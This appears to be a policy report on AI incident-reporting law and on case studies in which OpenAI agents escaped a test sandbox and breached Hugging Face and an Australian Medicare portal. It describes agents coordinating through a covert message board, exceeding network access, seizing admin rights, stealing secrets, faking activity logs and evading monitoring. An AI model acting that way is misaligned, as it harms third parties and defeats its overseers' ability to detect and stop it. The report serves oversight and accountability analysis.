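A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. OES asks for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company can file an amended report if it learns more.

When a company discovers that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its analysis of the bill that law enforcement could respond faster than OES in such cases. The company would still have 15 days to file its report with OES.

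The Legislature let companies choose who receives the 24-hour warning, as long as it is a law enforcement or emergency body that has jurisdiction and suits the kind of incident. For an attack on a hospital, that could mean the local police or the FBI. This flexibility is sensible because a cyberattack and a biological weapon need different responders, but unless a company has made a list beforehand, it may have to work out whom to call in the middle of the night. The state's own reporting channel is an online portal for both developers and members of the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A web form is adequate for a report due in 15 days, but a telephone call would be much better during an attack.

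The law doesn't define "discovering" either. The deadline might run from when anyone at the company learns what happened, or only from when the company concludes that the event meets the legal definition, which could take its lawyers weeks. The earlier starting point fits the law's purpose better. Legislators wrote that they wanted public authorities "promptly informed", and the right to amend a report means a company doesn't need all the facts before filing. But a company that wanted more time could argue for the later starting point.

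A company has no deadline for reporting an incident it hasn't noticed. Even if Gemini's break-ins had been reportable, Google's 15 days would have started only when it learned of them at the end of July. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but sets no standard for how well they must identify them.

Large developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to OES. This duty covers unreleased models and applies even if no accident has occurred, so it could give officials their first warning that a company is working with something dangerous. Because the summaries are periodic, they wouldn't alert officials promptly to an emergency such as a model escaping.

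### Secrecy and fines

The reports are exempt from California's public records law because the Legislature found that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. OES or the state's attorney general may share incident reports with the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public gets an annual summary without company names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

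A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Even that would have been small for OpenAI, and $1 million alone is unlikely to influence anyone's decision. Bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit probably matter more. The same penalty applies when a large developer breaks its own published framework. The published incident procedures may be so vague partly because precise ones would be easier for the attorney general to enforce.

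### The route to the directors

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel through which some employees can warn directors. It covers staff who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

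The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person, but the statute does not expressly forbid this.

LawAI considers the quarterly reports to the board important because they show directors what employees are worried about and whether the reporting channel works. The reports also give an AI company's board part of the reporting system that Delaware courts expect directors to set up. Anthropic updates its board quarterly on reports of noncompliance, which matches the legal minimum.

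A quarter is far too long in an emergency, though, because an engineer's anonymous warning could lawfully take three months to reach the directors. The engineer would do better to tell a manager directly, which the law also protects.

The protection covers employees but not contractors, who often do safety testing. An employee who reports anonymously in good faith, but without "reasonable cause" to believe the report, may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages.

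Under SB 53, covered employees may warn California's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk. California's older whistleblower law also protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. Neither law lists private hospitals among the recipients. If managers told the engineer in the test case to stay silent and the engineer called the hospital anyway, SB 53 would not clearly protect the engineer, even though patients' lives might depend on the call.

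### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the country's first law to require outside safety auditors. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. A company with nothing to report in California will therefore usually have nothing to report in New York or Illinois.

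The European Union chose a wider definition. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act, but can show that it does so in other ways.

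| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | In force from 1 January 2027 |
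| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | In force for signatories |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | In force for signatories |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | Same | In force for signatories |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | In force for signatories |

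Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. A reasonable suspicion that its model was responsible is enough. The company sends a first report by the deadline and adds to it as its investigation continues. This suits an emergency better than California's approach, because a suspicion may be all the company has at first.

The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company, including to what EU law calls the management body. In its supervisory role, this is the board or a committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which should oversee how the company assesses and reduces those risks. Executives are responsible for managing them, and everyone given responsibility must have adequate staff, money and information. California law requires less of directors, who need only receive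 the whistleblower reports. The Code sets deadlines for reporting to regulators, but none for telling the board.

### The hospital emergency under the reporting laws

In the test case, the engineer discovers at 02:00 on Saturday that an unreleased model is disrupting a hospital network. If this is a critical safety incident from the start, the deadlines are easy to calculate:

- **Sunday, 02:00.** The 24 hours for warning an appropriate authority in California run out.
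- **Tuesday, 02:00.** New York's 72 hours would run out, if the RAISE Act were already in force and covered the incident.
- **Sunday, 15 days after discovery.** California's full report is due at OES. The state's general rules on deadlines may extend this to the Monday.

However, the event may not qualify as a critical safety incident at 02:00, because nobody has been hurt. The model has escaped its developer's control, but loss of control counts only once it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk may exist if more than 50 patients at the hospital are in danger, but no harm has yet resulted from it. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and an imminent risk of death isn't enough to make an event qualify.

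If a patient were injured at 05:00 and the company found out at 06:00, it would have until 06:00 on Sunday to warn the authorities about the danger to everyone else. LawAI reads the rule the same way and says that, except in cases of deception, it will probably apply only after some harm has occurred and more is imminent. The company could also dispute whether the model "caused" the injury, for example if the patient suffered because an ambulance had to drive to another hospital.

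The reporting period could start earlier if the model had hidden its escape by falsifying its logs. The company might then have a reportable incident at 02:00, and the attack on the hospital would be good evidence of increased catastrophic risk. But the engineer would need to know that the logs were falsified, and few people could establish that during the first hours of an emergency.

The Assembly committee seems to have expected the rule to apply earlier. Its analysis gave the example of a company detecting that its model had helped develop a biological weapon, and described a duty to notify law enforcement "immediately". Under the final wording, a company that discovered such a weapon before anyone released it would have a strong argument that no critical safety incident had happened yet.

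The European deadlines probably wouldn't apply to this hospital attack. The AI Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, but this model is unreleased, and the hospital may well be in the United States. A signatory to the Code whose released model attacked a hospital in France would have to report by Monday if the disruption was serious and irreversible, or by Thursday if the attack counted only as a serious cybersecurity breach.

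None of these reporting rules requires the company to call the hospital. The police could pass on a warning, but the company could lawfully wait almost a day before giving them one.

### Why the threshold is so high

SB 53 is the result of two rounds of compromise. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which became the basis of SB 53.

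The Legislature weakened the new bill, SB 53, somewhat before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The Assembly committee had earlier noted a committee amendment that would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. The law omits that requirement too, so it does not give anyone the power to stop a model or require developers to disclose who has it.

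The technology industry group Chamber of Progress opposed even the weakened bill, complaining that it would make companies spend time and money "preparing for hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill. Wiener defended it after the Hugging Face breach, saying in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that he had worked hard to produce something meaningful that the governor would also sign.

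There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition, because models often misbehave in tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt were reportable, OES would receive many unimportant reports and might overlook an important one. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

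The breach at Hugging Face was much more serious than a model cheating on a test, but it still seems to have fallen outside the law. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm of a kind that nobody had reported, which left only deception. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, and that the exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. The statute's exception is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

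Arnold and Llerena were least sure that the breach demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured. In late August, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This finding makes the case for deception stronger than when Arnold and Llerena wrote or Snow testified, but it does less to resolve the doubt about catastrophic risk. California later sued OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

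The critics' most persuasive point is that a company has to work out whether its model deceived it, and how much more dangerous this makes the model, before it knows whether to report. But governments want incident reports largely to find out such things. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures, including some that harm nobody. To limit the burden, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the emergency is over. They accept that many incidents, perhaps including the Hugging Face breach, don't need a very fast report, as long as the government eventually gets the details.

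A duty to report whenever a model enters someone else's computer system without permission would avoid much of the difficulty. Such intrusions should be far rarer than cheating in tests, and an engineer can recognise one without estimating the probability of 50 deaths. The duty would have covered the breaches at Hugging Face and those involving Anthropic, Google and Meta.

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to Fortune (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California does not appear to have done so. A May 2026 copy of the law's reporting section on the legal database Counsel Stack still matches the original text. In September Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, but CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* mentions no change to the duty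 to report incidents.

A wider definition would not settle what officials could do with a report. LawAI notes that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. In July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a system down. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*. But the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, so the department might not learn of one in time to order a shutdown.

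### How nuclear plants do it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear power plants, requires operators to be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments indicating one. They must be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. They must then notify the NRC immediately, and no later than one hour after the declaration. The NRC staffs an operations centre around the clock to take these calls.

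If the engineer in the test case worked at a nuclear plant and saw an equally clear warning at 02:00, the plant would have to declare an emergency by 02:15. It would then have to notify state and local officials by 02:30 and the NRC by 03:15. SB 53 might not require the AI company to warn anyone. If it did, the company would have until Sunday morning.

The comparison is a little unfair to AI companies. Nuclear plants stay in one place, and their operators know in advance which officials to call. The operators have also had decades to agree on which readings indicate danger. An AI model might attack a system anywhere in the world, and the developer may need hours to find out who owns that system.

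The more useful difference is what triggers the call. Nuclear plants declare an emergency at one of four levels, and the lowest covers events that reduce the plant's safety without releasing dangerous radiation. An operator therefore calls without waiting for an injury or deciding whether a catastrophe has become more likely. AI developers could agree on similar signals, such as a model reaching the open internet from a sealed test environment, and on a phone number that someone answers at night.

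## The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong three times before the breach, first about 46 days before it. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, mainly from its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. The report describes the models' actions precisely, often to the minute, but is much vaguer about what people did.

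### The timeline

| Date | Event | Days from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff judge that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system | 6 before |
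| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 4 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 after |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | 6 after |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | 8 after |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the tests | 8 after |
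| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the breach and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 14 after |

OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible nine days after the breach began and a week after it ended. By then Hugging Face had detected, contained and announced the intrusion. Willison notes that Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it when it made the announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that a company has to spot such behaviour in close to real time to prevent a worse attack, for example on a bank or a hospital.

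Once OpenAI knew, it told the public within about a day, far sooner than Google did after learning of Gemini's break-ins.

All three alerts came on weekends: Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. The 19 July alert went off at 05:03 San Francisco time, where OpenAI is based, so the timing in the test case is plausible.

### The warnings before the breach

In May, agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its researchers. They also used it to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team saw them doing both around 26 May. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain whom the team told. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the company knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet,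 though it is more exact to say that one team knew.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". This wording does not make clear whether they could have stopped the test themselves or were advising someone else who could.

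Their judgement is understandable, because a model taking a hacking test will scan networks, and an engineer who stopped the test at every scan would never finish it. But the message board was not part of the test, and the responders had found agents working together even though OpenAI meant agents in most of its tests to work in isolation.

The agents' activity then grew so heavy that Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the next day found that agents had given themselves administrator rights and set up a permanent user account. The responders took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had exploited.

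The response was fast but focused on the software rather than the models. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. However, on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen agents using it in May.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what that person knew about the events of May and June.

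### Was it clear only in hindsight?

OpenAI argues in its defence that the early signals look clearer now than they did at the time. In the technical report, it writes that with hindsight some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, OpenAI goes further and admits a mistake, writing that they "should have" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

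The defence is partly persuasive. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so its staff had no earlier example to learn from. Models often cheat on hard tests, usually without serious consequences. Even a leader who knew about the message board on 6 July might have thought the problem was solved, because rebuilding Artifactory wiped the board and blocked the agents' route to administrator rights. The agents later got out again through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

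The defence is least convincing for the 7 July restart. By then OpenAI knew that agents in its own tests had taken control of an internal system. If a human intruder had done the same, the company would presumably have wanted to know the intruder's aim before reopening the system. Waiting another week would have delayed some test results. The leaders also lacked information that their colleagues already had, which the company could have passed on without hindsight.

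OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the tests involved in the breach. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

California's attorney general rejects the defence altogether. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of it in the preceding weeks. No court has yet tested these claims. "Missed" fairly describes the leaders' position on 5 July, since they did not know about the message board, but "ignored" is too strong for 27 June, when staff investigated the alert and made a judgement that turned out badly.

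An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim about hindsight, because if the labs had identified the challenge before July, OpenAI could have planned for it.

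There may have been other warnings. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries a Reuters investigation, cites people who said an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions. One of them said monitoring systems had also been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether the notes or the disconnections were linked to the July breach, though the notes resemble the messages that OpenAI later described. OpenAI said the investigation contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

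### Stopping the models

On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. The alert concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and nobody yet had a reason to connect it with Hugging Face. While responders investigated, the agents used stolen credentials at 14:43 UTC to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool, and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted the account about eight hours later.

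As in the test case, stopping the tests by mistake would have done little harm, so the responders could have stopped them first and investigated afterwards. OpenAI doesn't explain why they didn't. It says only that staff linked the alert to ExploitGym "later", so they may have needed several hours to work out which tests it came from.

A complete stop took much longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the main model or its close relatives, and on 25 July the company halted all training and use of that model. Even an engineer with full authority to stop a model has to be able to find every running copy, and OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

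OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face partly by luck. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system in its evidence.

The two companies might have discovered this on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. If they had compared technical evidence then, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the agents took over part of its network on 19 July. But Hugging Face may not have found the address by then, and the contact may have been only a routine enquiry. According to the Reuters investigation, the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July.

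### Who was told, and when

The record is clearer about when OpenAI informed other companies than about when it informed its own leaders. OpenAI says the teams handling the incident "reported regularly" to executive leadership, but gives no date for the first report. Sam Altman knew by 21 July at the latest, when he posted a statement about a "significant security incident" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI's accounts do not establish whether he or any other executive had heard about the June alert or the compromise on 5 July.

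The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also knew by 21 July. In its announcement that day, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls and their impact. The company had linked its models to the breach only a day earlier, so either the committee had received very few briefings by then, or the briefings began before OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI does not say when they started.

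It is even less clear when the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) learned of the breach. On 28 July OpenAI said it would take the results of its review to the SAG and the SSC once it was complete. In August it wrote that the investigation and the repairs had "been subject to review" through its safety governance processes, but again gave no dates. SAG members may have been involved from the first day, since they are senior safety staff, but nothing in OpenAI's accounts confirms this.

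Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's review of the incident was also taking place "with oversight from" the SSC. Overseeing a review is different from deciding what to do about a dangerous model. In the July announcement and the two August accounts, OpenAI does not attribute any decision to the SSC, including the first stops, the halt to training and the public disclosure. The briefings on controls concerned measures that management was already putting in place. The committee may have pressed for some of them in private, but OpenAI has not said so.

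Governments learned of the breach at different times. According to the people who spoke to Reuters, somebody alerted the FBI before OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, had noticed it. They did not say who, though Hugging Face, as the victim, is the obvious candidate. The FBI declined to comment.

In the week of the public disclosure, an OpenAI spokesperson said that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an unnamed person who said that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. Neither person identified an agency or gave a date, so it is unclear how soon OpenAI contacted the authorities after making the connection on 20 July. It could have taken an hour or two days.

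Other officials had to ask OpenAI for information. On 31 July, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to Altman to request a briefing and complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

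OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked the agents to the breach. It was slower or less clear about notifying others. By 28 July it had found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, one of them starting on 9 July. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners, but did not say when each had been told.

On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to write to the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July breach. It is unclear whether the team that saw agents on the internet that month knew about it. If the team did know, it could have warned Hugging Face six weeks before the breach that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' accounts. OpenAI does not mention sending a warning.

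### What the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that often keeps a security company's conclusions confidential.

METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, wrote the published review. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had seven questions to answer, including how the agents collaborated, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with records of their own actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

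OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the agents' behaviour in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems that ended on 19 July, and OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not asked to check its claims.

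The review therefore contains little about the company's decisions. It includes the dates of the June alert and the July restart, but the researchers were investigating what the agents did. Their brief did not include interviewing the staff on call on 27 June, or finding out who approved the restart and on what information.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review. METR says the company removed nothing important to the review's conclusions except where the text notes it. METR accepted no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

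Some readers thought these terms were too restrictive. Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, one complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another denied that the report was independent at all, arguing that METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and called for investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. A third pointed out that OpenAI had invited the researchers back twice after they reported gaps in their data.

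The criticism of the scope is fair, but the review was still valuable because without it OpenAI would be the only source on its agents' behaviour. The comparison with air crashes is useful because crash investigators look at people as well as machines, including what the crew knew and whom they told. METR's own proposal is narrower. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents like this one and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst. The proposal focuses on what drove the models' behaviour, so such an investigation could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face without explaining why nobody stopped them in June.

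### The promised reforms

OpenAI has not said whether anyone used its AI Safety Incident Response Plan on 27 June or 5 July. On 5 July staff opened a security incident, which would explain why they fixed the software and warned its maker but did not ask why the models had attacked it. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into its categories of safety and security incidents.

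OpenAI is therefore adding a procedure for misaligned models to the plan, beginning with severity triggers, which list the behaviours staff must escalate and the response each requires. Its examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Either would have covered what the internal team saw in May. With a rule like this, the responders on 27 June could not have treated the message board as a curiosity, provided the company had set the severity high enough.

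OpenAI also promises to specify which teams must take part in a response. This addresses the problem of 5 July, when the leaders in charge did not know what other staff had seen. But people on a team may each assume that a colleague has made the call, and OpenAI has not said that it will put a named person in charge of each incident.

The most important reform concerns decision rights. OpenAI says it will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate", and approve a restart. If it had settled who approves a restart before July, somebody would have had to take responsibility for resuming the tests on 7 July, and would have had a reason to ask what had happened in June. The company has not yet said who will hold these rights.

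Some changes were already in force in August. When the software that monitors models' reasoning raises one of its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, and someone had answered it promptly, the tests would have stopped at about 12:35 UTC, before the agents had time to read the 956 secrets. But the alert that day came from a different monitoring tool, and OpenAI might not have classed it as severe.

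In August OpenAI was still "developing" its severity triggers and the tools to find and halt tests across the company. The procedure it described has no step for telling the SSC or a government. In a future incident, telling either would still depend on other rules or on someone deciding to do so.

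## The Australian Medicare breach, June to November 2026

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection, but it took about four weeks to tell the Australian government about an earlier break-in. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August and reported it on 10 September, in an email to an address that anyone can use for cybersecurity tip-offs. The prime minister's office did not hear about it for another nine days.

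Much of the detail comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline in Australian Eastern Standard Time, which in those months was 17 hours ahead of San Francisco.

### What the agent did

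OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Between about 04:00 and 05:00 on Friday 19 June, it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

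OpenAI explained in its email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, other personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything or kept a way to get back in.

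The harm was therefore small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). He compared the portal to a yard with a fairly low fence. The first assurances about patient data came from OpenAI's own review, but the government also began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that in November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still said the available evidence pointed to no loss of personal data.

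Marles also said this was the first time an AI agent was known to have entered the Australian government's systems without authorisation. His account of the agents' other visits was too reassuring. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he described their contact with the health institute and two state bodies as apparently "entirely normal", but the later timeline includes the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute. By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state websites.

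Albanese gave the date of the breach as 18 June, which is also right, because it was still late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. Some reports put it a month later, including KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, which gives 18 July. Fortune carries almost the same Associated Press story with the date corrected to June. The July date wrongly places the breach after the attack on Hugging Face, when it happened three weeks before. If OpenAI had noticed the breach at the time, it would have had one more warning before that attack.

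### Where the time went

| From | To | Length | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, 19 June | OpenAI has recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Mainly OpenAI, which had not noticed what its agent did |
| OpenAI has recorded it | Email to Services Australia, 02:42 on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email | Staff see it, 14:12 on 11 September | 35.5 hours | Both: OpenAI chose the address, and the agency missed the email for a day |
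| Staff see it | Prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies hear of it, around 19 September | About 8 days | Mainly the government |
| They hear of it | Albanese tells the public, 24 September | About 5 days | Mainly the government |

The breach was announced 97 days after it happened, and OpenAI contacted no one in Australia for the first 83. For up to 54 of those days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about it. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments and websites, had not detected the intrusion, and Albanese asked for an inquiry into why the country's security agencies missed it. But OpenAI was running the agent and had the records of what it did. The company found the breach only through a retrospective review, begun after the Hugging Face attack, that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A search of that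 size was bound to take weeks, and monitoring the agent while it worked could have made it unnecessary.

The next 29 days are the hardest to defend. Somebody at OpenAI knew by 12 August that one of its models had broken into a foreign government's server. On 26 August the company published its accounts of the Hugging Face breach and promised in them to clarify who coordinates notices to affected parties. It then took another two weeks to email Australia. In its favour, the review was producing many cases that needed checking. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents by 6 October. Even with that many notices to send, it could have made governments among the first to be told.

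The email then reached an inbox that Services Australia's cybersecurity staff were supposed to check daily. They missed it on the Thursday and began assessing it on Friday afternoon. The timeline lists no further steps until Monday 14 September, when they started testing whether the weakness was real. They confirmed it on Tuesday with help from specialists who test systems by trying to break into them.

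Until then, the agency had handled the email much as it might handle a tip from a stranger, and its caution was reasonable. But about four more days passed before the news reached the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the response to serious cyber incidents, or Australia's AI Safety Institute, and that delay is harder to explain. The coordinator and the institute could have questioned OpenAI while the agency's technicians worked on the portal.

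Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on Tuesday 22 September. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, twelve days earlier. The tabled messages also describe delays by OpenAI, so the government was not responsible for all of that wait.

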